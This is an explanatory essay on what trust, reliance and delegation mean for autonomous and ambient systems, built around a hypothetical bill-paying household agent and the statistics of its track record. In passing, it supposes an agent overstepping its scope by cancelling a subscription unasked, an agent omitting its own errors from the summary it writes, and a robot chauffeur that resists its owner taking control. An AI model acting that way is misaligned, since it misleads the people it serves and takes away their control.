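# Trust in autonomous and ambient systems: its technical, social and legal meanings, and how it changes as systems take more decisions

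## The basic terms: trust, reliance, delegation, autonomous and ambient systems

Researchers in philosophy, engineering, the social sciences and law study trust in autonomous and ambient systems, machines that recommend, decide and act for people. Their work covers both the trust people place in these systems and the trust the systems deserve. Some of the systems work visibly, such as a program that books a flight on request, while others are built into a wall, a ceiling or a phone and work without being asked. A growing number handle money. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI announced a digital wallet that lets its AI agents (programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks) buy things for their users.

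Depending on the discipline, "trust" in a machine can mean risk, predictability, robustness, safety or accountability. According to *Towards a Policy-as-a-Service Framework to Enable Compliant, Trustworthy AI and HRI Systems* (2020), these different meanings confuse people who have to work together.

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust is the willingness to depend on someone or something when being let down would leave you worse off. Accounts differ on what else it requires, but most treat it as a three-part relation: A trusts B to do X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* takes this formula from the political scientist Russell Hardin. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* illustrates why X matters with a person who trusts a neighbour to water the plants during a holiday but not to look after a daughter. Some philosophers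 hold that simply trusting a person, as an infant trusts its mother, is more basic than trusting someone to do a task. For machines, the task is hard to leave out. The textbook chapter *The Elephant in the Room* dismisses the question of whether you can trust something as meaningless until someone specifies what for.

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) makes risk a precondition of trust. The person must see that a bad outcome is possible and want to avoid it. A loan officer who depends on a computed credit score meets this condition, since the applicant may default. It is not met when someone asks a program a question out of curiosity, already knowing the answer, so a survey of that person's "trust" in the program would measure something else. Distrust, on the same account, is a refusal to accept the risk because one believes the other party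 may not act in one's interest, which is more than a lack of trust.

Reliance requires less than trust. To rely on something is to act on the assumption that it will work, whatever one feels about it. A person who sets an alarm clock for six and goes to sleep relies on the clock, even with some doubt about the battery. If the clock fails, the sleeper will be disappointed but hardly betrayed. Most philosophers regard trust as reliance plus something else, but they disagree about what else it requires and whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on.

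Researchers who run experiments instead treat trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) cites evidence that the trust people report and the reliance they show can diverge. For example, an employee whose firm requires a scheduling program relies on it every working day but may distrust it the whole time. Frequent use and high scores on trust questionnaires are therefore only weak evidence of each other.

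Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a system, and of the people and firms behind it, that would make trust in the system well placed. A plumber who does sound work at a fair price is trustworthy even if nobody trusts her enough to hire her. In *Who to Trust, How and Why*, Duenser and Douglas (2023) reviewed 172 papers on AI that discussed trust and found that writers often used "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably. A company that confuses the two may assume that improving its system has won users' trust, or that having users' trust means its system is good.

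Warranted trust is trust supported by good evidence that a system is trustworthy for the task in question. If two drivers use the same garage, one because the waiting room is attractive and the other because its repairs have held for ten years, only the second driver's trust is warranted, though both may get their brakes mended equally well. Jacovi and colleagues turn this into a causal test, which asks whether a user's trust would fall if the program got worse but its screen stayed the same. If it would, the trust was warranted; otherwise, it was based on the screen. Under this test, even trust in a perfectly good system can be unwarranted, if the user trusts it for the wrong reason.

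The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes justified trust, which rests on good evidence, from well-grounded trust, whose object really is trustworthy. Trust that is warranted by evidence is justified, but it can still end badly because good evidence can mislead. For example, a garage with a fine record may have hired a careless mechanic last week.

Calibration is the match between how much a person trusts a system and how well it performs. Suppose a program reads 95 out of 100 bills correctly. A user who never checks its output overtrusts it, meaning they trust it more than its performance justifies, while one who retypes every bill by hand undertrusts it. Duenser and Douglas connect overtrust with misuse of a technology and undertrust with disuse. One such error is automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated output despite evidence against it, as when a user approves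 a $4,000 gas bill because the program has marked it as normal.

### Delegation and scope

Delegation is giving a system authority to decide or act on one's behalf. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) uses the word more broadly, to include adopting an answer that an AI system has proposed or leaving its output unrevised. Under the narrower definition, a person who reads a recommendation and then acts on it has taken advice but kept the authority to decide.

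Trust often leads to delegation, but the two are different. In a common model from research on automation, people hand a task to a machine when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in themselves. A tired person may therefore delegate to a system they trust little, because they have even less confidence in themselves. Delegation is also easier to observe. *Following Delegation Traces to Study Human Oversight in Interaction with Multimodal AI* (2026) describes trust as a subjective judgement and delegation as something that shows in how people allocate control.

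Every delegation has a scope, the set of actions that the delegate is authorised to take. "Pay the electricity bill" sets a narrow scope. "Keep the household's accounts in order" sets a wide one with unclear limits, since it might or might not include cancelling a magazine subscription. A user who receives advice needs to know whether it is correct. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) points out that once a system acts, the user must also ask whether it should have taken the action at all. For example, a system might pay the correct amount on a bill that it was not authorised to pay.

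### Automated, autonomous and ambient systems

An automated system, such as a washing machine or a trading program, carries out a task that a person would otherwise do by hand. An autonomous system is an automated system that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The American law firm Fenwick makes this distinction for payments in *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?*, where it contrasts "autopay" for recurring bills with adaptive AI systems that act under delegated authority. Autopay makes no choices because it sends the money on the day the customer fixed.

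An ambient system is built into its surroundings and senses and responds without being called on each time. Engineers were already listing "ambient computing" among the coming challenges for dependable systems in 2004. A system can be ambient without being autonomous, or the reverse, because ambience depends on where the system sits and what triggers it, while autonomy depends on who approves its actions.

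| System | Autonomous? | Ambient? |
|---|---|---|
| Autopay for a recurring bill | No: the customer fixed the payment in advance | No: it works inside a bank account |
| Thermostat | No: it follows one rule about temperature | Yes: it senses the room and responds unasked |
| Driverless car | Yes: it steers and brakes without approval | No: a passenger calls it for each trip |
| Microphone that drafts medical notes | No: a doctor approves each note before it enters the record | Yes: it picks up the conversation in the room |
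| Gas-tank monitor that orders refills | Yes: it selects a supplier and places the order | Yes: it watches the tank level unasked |

The gas tank example comes from *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note by Davidovic and Tourpe (2026) for the International Monetary Fund. They use it to illustrate "agentic AI", their term for autonomous systems that sense their environment, set goals and perform multi-step tasks with little human input.

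The boundaries are less tidy than the table. A thermostat that learns a family's habits and sets its own schedule has begun to choose. The microphone would become autonomous on the day a clinic let its notes go straight into the record, with no change to the device. And a driverless car is ambient enough from the pavement, where a pedestrian meets it without having called anything. (The car industry grades automation on a scale from 0 to 5, which describes how much of the driving a person still does.)

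### A household agent that pays bills

One example can illustrate all these terms. A household has a software agent with access to its post, email and bank account, and gives the agent more to do over time.

1. **The agent suggests.** It reads the incoming bills and recommends which to pay this week. A member of the household makes the payments.
2. **The agent pays after approval.** It prepares each payment, and the money moves only when a person has agreed.
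3. **The agent pays alone.** It decides which bills to pay, and when, within a scope that the household has set.

At the end of 2026, commercial practice is mostly in the first two stages. Big American banks let outside AI agents see customers' accounts but not move money on their own, according to PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026), so these agents can do little more than suggest. ChatGPT Wallet is at the approval stage. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items, sees the total, selects a card and confirms with a security check such as a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects users eventually to delegate purchases within set limits on spending, categories or time periods, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet, Letting AI Agents Pay for Purchases*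 (2026).

Davidovic and Tourpe call the change a move from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". In older payment systems, a person specifies each payment. An agent that pays on its own is given objectives and constraints, such as "keep the lights on and spend no more than 600 dollars a month", and has to turn them into particular payments. The household now has to trust the agent to interpret what it wants, where before it had to trust the agent to read a bill correctly.

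### Three questions about whether a system can be trusted

An engineer who asks whether the household agent can be trusted wants to know whether it will perform as specified. The standard vocabulary comes from *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. They call a system dependable if it can deliver "service that can justifiably be trusted", and they define trust as "accepted dependence". A system meets their second definition of dependability if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. The agent can fail by departing from its specification, for instance by paying a bill late, or because the specification describes the job badly. If the specification is "pay every invoice by its due date" and a supplier sends the same invoice twice, the agent will follow the specification and pay twice.

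Social scientists ask whether and why people will accept the agent and depend on it. People judge a system by the institutions around it as well as by its performance. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?* (2025) cites the sociologists Niklas Luhmann and Georg Simmel on this point. Luhmann held that trust between people grows from individual experience, but that trust in social systems supports this learning. Simmel studied bank credit, which combines trust in people with trust in a system. A family that lets an agent pay its rent may know nothing about the software but a good deal about its bank. A family may also refuse an excellent agent because a relative once lost money to a bad one.

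Lawyers ask who must prove what, and who must pay, if the agent fails. Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice. The customer says she never authorised such a payment, but the bank has a record of a valid transfer. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026), an account of a banking conference, notes that a bank may see what an agent spent without seeing what the customer authorised. Existing payment law developed around human decisions, and Davidovic and Tourpe count liability among the unresolved questions. Law also has its own idea of trustworthiness. *Legal Provocations for HCI* (2022), which discusses the European Union's AI Act as then proposed, describes this idea as informed by the ethical one but not reducible to it.

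The three answers can differ. An agent may meet its specification even though nobody wants it, or be popular even though it often makes mistakes. It may also work well and please its users in a country where no court has decided who bears the loss if it pays a thief.

### The parties involved

Other people besides the household have a stake in what the agent does. The *user* is the person for whom the agent acts. A *bystander* is someone who did not choose the system but is affected by it, such as a lodger who loses heating because the agent failed to pay the gas bill. The *developer* builds the system. The *deployer* puts it to use. A bank that buys an agent from a software firm and offers it to customers is a deployer, and a company that builds and runs its own agent is both developer and deployer. The *regulator* sets the rules for the others and checks that they comply.

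Trust exists between all of these parties. In *Trust Me?*, McGarry (2021) reported on a workshop of 22 experts from universities, industry and the media and concluded that trust in autonomous machines is a "distributed concern". One participant's firm supplied recommendations to online marketplaces, which passed them on to buyers and sellers, so shoppers depended on a company whose name they might never see. As Duenser and Douglas observe, people may also use a technology while distrusting its creators, perhaps because they have confidence in the regulations that bind those creators.

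Having many parties involved can also create a *responsibility gap*, a harm for which someone seems answerable although no person meets the usual conditions for blame. If the household agent, paying bills on its own, leaves the lodger without heating in January, the user may not have known of the bill, the bank may have followed its procedures, and the developer may have been unable to foresee that particular mistake.

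## Whether a machine can be trusted or only relied on

When the household agent fails to pay the gas bill, its owner will probably complain that it let her down. Many philosophers who write about trust would reply that it only disappointed her, and that any stronger term, including "let down", is a mistake. Their reasons come from accounts of trust between people, most of which were written before software could pay a bill.

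### What trust adds to reliance

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it depends on another person's goodwill. To trust someone, for Baier, is to accept that they could harm you through ill will or indifference, but not to expect that they will. Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. If he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because they had depended on his habits, not on his goodwill towards them. Customers can likewise go on relying on a shop after someone has poisoned the food on its shelves, because they count on the new guards and the shopkeeper's wish for profit, even though they no longer trust.

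Baier adds that people usually trust someone *with* something they care about, and that the person trusted has some discretion in looking after it. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple has acted in an untrustworthy way, however kind the intention. This fits the household agent rather well. A family that tells the agent to "keep the accounts in order" hands over something it values, along with room for judgement, and an agent that cancels a magazine subscription unasked has overstepped much as the babysitter did. But the agent lacks the babysitter's goodwill. Baier does allow trust in "artificial" persons such as firms and nations, so the family could trust the bank that supplies the agent.

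Russell Hardin's account of trust, which he calls encapsulated interest, requires less warmth. In his view, I trust you when I think you have reasons of your own to take my interests seriously, typically because you want our dealings to continue. The agent has no future business to lose, but its supplier does, so a household that pays a monthly fee has some reason to expect the supplier to take its interests seriously. The household would have less reason if the supplier earned most of its money from energy companies that paid for referrals.

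Katherine Hawley argued that commitment, rather than motives or goodwill, is the mark of trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains her view with the example of someone who regularly brings too much lunch to work. A colleague may come to rely on the leftovers, but this isn't trust, because the person has made no commitment to supply them. *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions* (Donati, 2024) quotes another of Hawley's examples. If a friend promises to look after a glass vase and carelessly breaks it, you may feel betrayed and ask for an apology. If a shelf collapses under the vase, you may be upset, but it would be odd to demand an apology from the shelf.

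Hawley wanted her account to explain distrust as well. The University of St Andrews, where she taught, gives the example of a table, which nobody relies on to tell the time but nobody distrusts either, because distrust requires believing that someone has a commitment and will not keep it. On this account, the household agent would be like the table. An owner who checks every payment is not relying on the agent. If she distrusts anyone, it is the firm that promised her the bills would be paid on time.

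Onora O'Neill gave a well-known counterexample to Baier, retold in Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, in which a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting goodwill. O'Neill also makes a more practical point, that more trust is not in itself an improvement, since deceivers often win it. She argues for aiming instead at trustworthiness, with evidence that lets people recognise it. If a developer gave the household agent a friendly voice and had it use everyone's first name, the family might trust it more even though it was no quicker at paying the bills.

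### The category-mistake argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that trust may be unwarranted because the conditions for it do not exist, as between people who feel only antagonism for each other. This is a more basic error than trusting too much. Some philosophers think all trust in machines makes this error, and call it a category mistake, like asking what colour a number is.

Mark Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) gives the argument at length. It responds to the European Commission's High-level Expert Group on AI, which proposed in 2019 that people should be able to trust the technology itself as well as the organisations behind it.

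1. A person who trusts has confidence in the other party, believes it competent for the task, and is vulnerable to what it does. All of this can hold for mere reliance too.
2. Trust also leaves open the possibility of betrayal. Betrayal differs from disappointment because of the other party's motive, which must be either goodwill or a commitment to do what it ought to do.
3. Acting from goodwill requires being moved by the thought that someone is counting on you, and so requires feeling. Acting from a commitment requires understanding what is expected, being free to refuse, and being a fit subject of blame.
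4. AI systems have no feelings and cannot answer for what they do.
5. People can therefore rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

The argument's second step is the easiest to reject. On what Ryan calls the rational account, trust is a well-founded prediction that the other party will come through, and motives do not matter. Ryan agrees that AI can satisfy this account but denies that the account describes trust. He cites an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats his female staff properly only because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behaviour and depend on it, but they would hardly say they trusted him. Ryan also draws on O'Neill's observation that competent judges with the same evidence ought to agree about how reliable someone is, but may reasonably differ about whether to trust them. Former enemies, for example, sometimes sign a peace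 treaty despite a very poor record of reliability.

The employer example is a good objection to the rational account of trust between people, but it is less clear that the objection applies to machines. The staff withhold trust because they know the employer has a bad motive and would act on it if the sanctions were removed. The household agent has no hidden contempt for the family, so a sound prediction of its behaviour leaves out less than a sound prediction of the employer's. Ryan could answer that having no bad motives is not the same as having good ones, but the two sides would then be disagreeing about little more than the meaning of "trust".

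The fourth step is partly out of date. Ryan limited his argument to narrow AI, meaning systems for specific tasks, because he regarded general AI as speculative, and he described a machine's emotional reactions as pre-defined and programmed. That description poorly fits an agent that can read a landlord's letter, draft a reply and propose paying in instalments, since no programmer wrote the reply in advance. But his central claim is that nothing matters to the machine. He already allowed that a system might act as people do without being moved by anything, so fluent behaviour does not refute this claim. Nor does it confirm it, because the claim rests on a view about which things can feel, and observing an agent's behaviour cannot settle that.

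Ryan's argument about answerability is stronger. He discusses Herman Tavani's imagined case of a driverless car with a robot chauffeur called Johnny. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital, so he orders Johnny to drive through a red light. Johnny refuses, and resists when Tavani tries to take the wheel. Tavani feels let down, but grants that it would be unfair to accuse Johnny of betrayal, since its programming left it unable to do otherwise.

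Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy helps its makers avoid responsibility. If a software fault in a self-driving car causes a crash, he thinks it would be absurd for the manufacturer to deny responsibility on the grounds that the car is autonomous. That may be right, but it does not show that trust in the car is impossible, since a patient can trust a surgeon and still hold the hospital to account.

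### Trust in the people behind the machine

One reply accepts Ryan's conclusion about machines but keeps most of what people want "trust" to mean. On this view, trust in the household agent is really trust in the developer who built it and the bank that deployed it. Both have motives, make commitments and can apologise. Ryan does not object to this, and he recommends that the field concentrate on making organisations trustworthy.

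People often trust a whole setting by default, such as a hospital or a department store, without picking out anyone in it. Jeff Buechner and Tavani went further and argued that people can trust a network that includes artificial agents in the same way, giving an eBay auction as an example. Ryan replied that buyers trust the company and its staff to deal with fraud, but only rely on the website to work. In another of Buechner and Tavani's examples, a passenger who gets poor service on a flight may resent the airline without resenting any particular steward. Ryan argued that if resentment is directed at the airline as a whole, trust presumably is too, and does not extend to each component, human or software.

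Nguyen raises two difficulties for the view that trust in an object is always trust in its designers. First, designers do not fully understand some systems, including machine-learning systems, so trust in the designers' intentions does not cover everything the user depends on. Second, the history of the particular object matters. A climber deciding whether to use an old rope wants to know what has happened to that rope, and the manufacturer's good intentions are irrelevant. An agent that has spent a year adjusting to one family's habits is in some ways like the old rope, so the family might think highly of the bank and still be unsure about the agent.

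The rope example shows that people must assess the object separately from its maker. Ryan could accept that and call this an assessment of reliability. Nguyen needs a different account of trust to argue that people can trust the object itself.

### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen proposes that trusting something, in one sense of the word, means no longer asking whether it will do its job. A person crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground at every step but tests it first, while on a pavement the same person thinks about something else. This kind of trust combines a disposition to accept that the thing will work with a second disposition to deflect questions about the first. Strong enough evidence can still overcome this resistance, but an occasional doubt does not end trust, just as one uneven paving stone does not make a person wary of pavements.

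On this account, a thing can be trusted even if it has no motives. Nguyen describes losing trust in other drivers after a head-on collision. He thought no worse of the average driver's goodwill and relied on other drivers as much as before, but he could no longer put that reliance out of his mind. Beginning climbers know that the rope will hold but worry anyway, so one trainer has them jump off the wall repeatedly until falling bores them.

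Betrayal is harder to explain when the trusted thing has no motives. Nguyen argues that things a person uses without question become part of how she thinks and acts, so their failure feels like the failure of her own memory or hands. A phone that starts scrolling by itself provokes a sharper reaction than the annoyance of a collapsing bookshelf, because its owner had been using it almost as an extension of herself. Nguyen calls this reaction alienation, and regards it as a kind of betrayal or something close to it. He says he is not arguing that simple objects deserve moral criticism, and he means his account to supplement accounts of trust in people.

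In Nguyen's sense, a family does not yet trust its household agent while someone examines each payment before approving it, even if everyone likes the agent. They begin to trust it when they stop checking, which may not be when they first let it pay alone. Someone who taps "approve" without reading already trusts the agent, but a person who lets it pay alone and still goes through the bank statement every evening does not.

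Nguyen thinks that people with limited attention need this attitude, and that it is both useful and dangerous because it saves effort by removing checks. He and his wife keep a shared shopping list online, and whoever is in the shop buys what is on it. The arrangement works because neither of them questions the list, but for the same reason, if the company hosting the list added an item, one of them would probably buy it. He describes a modern kind of gullibility, in which a person builds any new technology into daily life without considering what could later change inside it. An update to the household agent might alter how it ranks bills, and a family that had stopped checking would not notice.

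Coliva (2025) goes further in the same direction in *Hinge trust*, which draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty* to describe trust as a basic stance that comes before justified belief and extends to objects, surroundings and one's own senses. She denies that trust at this level is reliance plus goodwill or commitment. If she is right, the argument against trusting machines starts from too narrow an idea of trust. Her account seems more helpful for a building whose doors and lights have always worked than for an agent that a family chose last month after reading reviews, because the family already had beliefs about software and banks and could weigh them.

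### Functions, contracts and social relations

Other replies keep the idea that trust involves an expectation the trusted party ought to meet, but base that "ought" on something other than the party having a mind. Mariarosaria Taddeo ties trust in digital technology to delegating a task and then not supervising it, which a person can do whether or not the delegate has feelings. Andrea Ferrario, Michele Loi and Eleonora Viganò similarly start from a willingness to rely on a system without seeking more information about it, and treat trust held for good reasons as a further layer. Jacovi and colleagues describe "contractual" trust as the belief that a system will keep to a stated or implied contract, such as reading bills correctly in a given format. The contract defines what counts as failure, and the machine need not have agreed to it.

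Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp develop the functional idea furthest. According to Donati, they hold that an AI system is trustworthy to the extent that it is disposed to meet the obligations that come from its function. Some obligations come from what the designer meant the system to do, and others from the reliable performance that keeps it in use. This explains why requirements vary between systems. A program that scores mortgage applicants should be able to explain a refusal, while a diagnostic program may not need to explain its diagnosis to patients who could not follow the medical reasoning.

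Defining an agent's function by its designer's intentions is a problem because users may not share them. If an energy company paid a developer to make the household agent favour that company, the agent would be doing what its designer intended by steering the family there, but the family would still have a grievance. Anyone giving a functional account has to say whose purposes set the function. For an agent acting on someone's behalf, the natural answer is that person's, within the scope she gave the agent.

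Mark Coeckelbergh argues that trust grows out of the social relations people already have, rather than from checking a list of conditions first. Robots that appear to us as something like another person can enter such relations and attract what he calls "quasi-trust". An experiment by Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves in the 1990s, recounted in *The Elephant in the Room*, gives this idea some support. People who had worked with a computer rated its performance, some on the same computer and others on a different one. Those who used the same computer gave less varied and more positive ratings, as though they were being polite to it, even though all the participants knew it was a computer.

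Ullmann (2023), in *Causes and Reasons*, thinks the vocabulary of persons and things is inadequate for such cases and proposes a third category, the "sobject", for machines that act on people and that people cannot fully predict or control. She calls interactions with these machines "techno-social" to avoid implying that the interactions are social in the human sense.

Ryan accepts that people can have quasi-trust but considers it misplaced. The experiment does not help decide between him and Coeckelbergh, because politeness to a computer shows how people behave but not whether the behaviour is appropriate. It does suggest that telling users to say "rely" will not much change how they feel.

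### Agents that accept instructions and report on their work

The shelf in Hawley's example made no commitment to hold the vase, but an agent in 2026 can reply "The rent will go out on Friday" and send a message on Friday night to confirm it. Karen Jones, a philosopher who revised Baier's account, holds that a trustworthy person treats the fact that someone is counting on her as a reason to do what they are counting on her for. An agent told that the family will lose the flat if the rent is late may well put that payment ahead of its other tasks, which is, in its effects, the responsiveness Jones describes.

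Whether this is the responsiveness Jones had in mind depends on the same question as Ryan's fourth step, because a system can adjust to the information that somebody is counting on it and still not care that they are. Hawley's account gives a clearer result. Whoever makes a commitment takes on an obligation, and the agent has no means to make up for breaking it. If the bank offers the agent to customers as something that keeps its commitments, the bank has committed itself, just as a receptionist who says "the doctor will call by noon" commits the practice.

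Baier pointed out that people given discretion can misuse it and pass the result off as an honest mistake, so trusting them includes trusting them not to mislead us about how they used it. The same problem arises when an agent that handles a family's payments writes its own monthly summary, because the summary may leave out a payment the agent got wrong. Whether or not this counts as lying, the effect on the family is much the same, and they need a record the agent did not write, such as the bank statement.

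Donati suggests that trust comes in degrees, and that systems such as driverless cars and armed drones fall between people and inanimate objects. She does not consider them moral agents, but she thinks it is equally wrong to class them with shelves, because they assess a situation and make a choice with moral consequences. She recognises that high stakes alone cannot justify the distinction, since a landmine has terrible effects and is still an ordinary object. For her, the drone differs because it assesses and decides under uncertainty. This is a good reason to expect more of those who design and deploy the drone, but a weaker reason to think that it could betray anyone. Donati leaves the full account for later work.

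### Whom resentment fits

The distinction between trust and reliance affects what a user may reasonably feel and demand after a failure. Suppose the household agent misreads a smudged date and pays the gas bill a week late. The developer had tested it carefully and told customers that it sometimes misread dates. The owner can be annoyed, and she may be entitled to a refund of the late fee, but it is hard to name anybody who has wronged her. Now suppose the developer had known for months that the agent was skipping gas bills and had kept quiet to protect sales. The owner might see no difference in the agent's behaviour, but this time the people who decided to say nothing have wronged her, and she can reasonably resent them.

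None of the main accounts would have her resent the agent itself. For Baier, Hardin and Hawley it lacks what trust requires. Nguyen lets her feel betrayed by it, but as she might by her own memory, and he keeps moral criticism for agents. The philosophers who disagree about the word "trust" could therefore agree about where to send the complaint. (Cases in which there seems to be nobody to send it to belong to the debate over responsibility gaps.)

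They would still disagree about what to ask of the system. Ryan wants policymakers to replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" or drop the phrase. Donati sides with Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues, who argue for keeping "trustworthy" because reliability leaves out fairness and transparency. For example, a lending program might reliably make unfair decisions. Ryan can reply that fairness should be demanded from the lender instead of the program, though in most cases either demand would lead to the same changes in the program. The European Union has kept the word, and its AI Act lists the uptake of "trustworthy artificial intelligence" among its purposes.

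A failure can also wrong someone who has not been betrayed. The lodger who loses heating because of the unpaid gas bill may never have heard of the agent, and so never trusted it or the firm behind it. In that case, neither has betrayed the lodger. But if the firm hid the fault, the lodger has as good a complaint against it as the owner has.

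## What engineers mean by trust and what evidence can support it

The family and its lodger both want to know, before the gas bill is due, whether the agent will pay it. Engineers try to give an answer that someone else can check. They have used the word "trust" for several different things, from a judgement about a whole system to a number that a program calculates.

### Accepted dependence

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence. They treat dependence as a matter of degree, so A depends on B to the extent that B's dependability affects A's. Accepting dependence means judging that its level is tolerable. The parties may write that judgement into a contract, but it can also be implicit, unthinking or even unwilling. For example, a tenant may unwillingly accept dependence on an app because the landlord takes rent only through it.

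This definition lets us roughly measure A's trust in B by how little A does to tolerate B's failures. A family that keeps a spare month's rent in a second account trusts the agent less, in this sense, than a family with no reserve, regardless of how much trust either reports on a questionnaire. This is close to Nguyen's idea that trust begins when checking stops, except that here a backup counts against trust even if nobody thinks about it.

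Dependability has several parts. The agent should be ready when a bill arrives (availability), keep working correctly (reliability), cause no catastrophe (safety), resist improper alteration (integrity) and be repairable (maintainability). Security adds confidentiality. These aims can conflict. An agent that freezes all payments at the first sign of fraud is safer but less available, and it may be unable to pay the rent on the day it is due.

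Avižienis and colleagues also distinguish faults, errors and failures. Suppose a programmer writes the agent to assume that every invoice puts the month before the day. This fault lies dormant while all the family's suppliers are American. Then a British firm sends an invoice due on 03/04, and the agent stores 4 March instead of 3 April, which is an error. When the agent pays the bill a month early, that is a failure. It may have paid hundreds of bills correctly before then with the fault in place, so a good track record doesn't show that a system is free of faults.

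### Trusted components and zero trust

In computer security, a "trusted" component is one whose failure can break the security policy, the rules the system has to enforce. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* gives the example of an American intelligence employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat. He is not trustworthy, but he is still trusted in this sense because his position lets him do the damage.

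A good design therefore has few trusted components. Suppose a household's policy is that no more than 600 dollars may leave its account in a month, and that money may go only to firms it owes. An agent that only suggests payments can't break either rule by itself, but it can break both once it pays without approval. If the bank enforces the 600-dollar limit on its own computers, the agent is no longer a trusted component for the spending rule, and no fault in it can cost the household more than 600 dollars a month. The agent is still trusted to pay the right firms, and so is the email account that receives the invoices, because a forged invoice could send money to a thief.

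The policy may also describe the job badly, as any specification can. For example, neither rule above stops the agent from paying the gas company 500 dollars for a 50-dollar bill.

"Zero trust" design applies similar caution to access. Older company networks let anyone who had got inside move around fairly freely. In *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020), the American standards institute NIST instead sets out a design in which systems check each request, and grant nothing merely because the request comes from inside the network or from a device the company owns. A bank that worked this way would check the household agent's 300th payment request against the family's instructions just as it checked the first.

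The name is an exaggeration, because the component that does the checking is itself trusted: a fault in it would break the policy. The checker may also take an agent's good record into account, as long as that record alone is not enough to grant access.

### Trust as a computed score

Stephen Marsh's doctoral thesis, *Formalising Trust as a Computational Concept* (1994), gave software agents a way to decide whether to cooperate with each other. Each agent holds a number between −1 and +1 for its general trust in another agent. It multiplies this by the importance of the situation and by what it stands to gain, and cooperates if the product exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises with the perceived risk and falls with the other agent's perceived competence. For example, if general trust is 0.8, importance is 0.9 and gain is 0.5, the product is 0.36, so the agent cooperates at a threshold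 of 0.3. If general trust is only 0.6, the product is 0.27 and the agent refuses. The formula makes the reasoning explicit, but someone still has to supply the value for general trust.

*The Beta Reputation System* (2002), by Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail, calculates the number from past results instead. After *s* successes and *f* failures, it estimates the chance that the next attempt will succeed as (*s* + 1)/(*s* + *f* + 2). The formula comes from Bayesian statistics. It treats every success rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely at first, and each observation then shifts weight towards the rates that fit it. The estimate is the average of the resulting beta distribution. An agent with no history gets 0.5, and one that has made 98 payments without an error gets 0.99.

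Another agent with 989 correct payments and 9 wrong ones also scores 0.99 (990/1,000). The family would know much more about this agent, because the uncertainty around its score is only about a third as large, but the score alone doesn't show this. The score also treats all failures alike, so a late magazine subscription payment and a missed rent payment each add one to *f*.

Jøsang and Ismail include a "forgetting factor" because old evidence can go stale. It reduces the weight of each observation as new ones arrive. If each payment counts 0.9 times as much as the one after it, even an endless run of successes adds up to only ten payments' worth of evidence, and the score cannot rise above 11/12, or about 0.92. An operator who wants the score to respond quickly to change must give up some of the confidence a long record would bring.

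### How much a clean record proves

A score of 0.99 suggests an error rate of about 1%, but the family may care more about how high the agent's error rate could be, given what they have seen. Suppose the agent has made *n* payments without an error, and that each payment had the same chance *p* of going wrong, independently of the others. The chance of seeing no errors is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

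If the agent makes 300 payments without an error, the family can rule out error rates above 1% with 95% confidence, because an agent with a 1% error rate would get through 300 payments without an error only about once in twenty attempts. The family can't rule out a rate of 0.9% with the same confidence. A household with 15 bills a month would need 20 months to collect this much evidence.

| Payments without an error | Beta estimate of success | Error rates ruled out (95% confidence) | Time needed |
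|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | None | None |
| 98 | 0.99 | Above about 3% | 6 to 7 months |
| 300 | 0.997 | Above about 1% | 20 months |
| 3,000 | 0.9997 | Above about 0.1% | Nearly 17 years |

A developer with 100,000 such customers sees 3,000 payments in under two hours, enough to establish a low average error rate. It is less clear whether that average applies to a family with bills in two currencies and a bankrupt energy supplier.

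The count is also accurate only if somebody would recognise an error. Avižienis and colleagues use the term "oracle problem" for the task of deciding whether an output is correct. If the agent overpays the water company by four dollars a month and nobody compares the bill with the meter, the household will count all twelve payments a year as successes.

This method cannot demonstrate very low failure rates. *Dependability foundations*, a set of teaching slides, cites an avionics design target of 10⁻⁹, which engineers usually state as one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that from experience alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. Engineers therefore have to get most of their confidence from analysing the design and testing its parts.

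### Driverless miles

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the American research institute RAND. The death rate on American roads was then about 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. Dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles, the distance a driverless fleet would have to cover without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to drive that far. Estimating the fleet's death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, because that precision requires data on nearly a hundred deaths.

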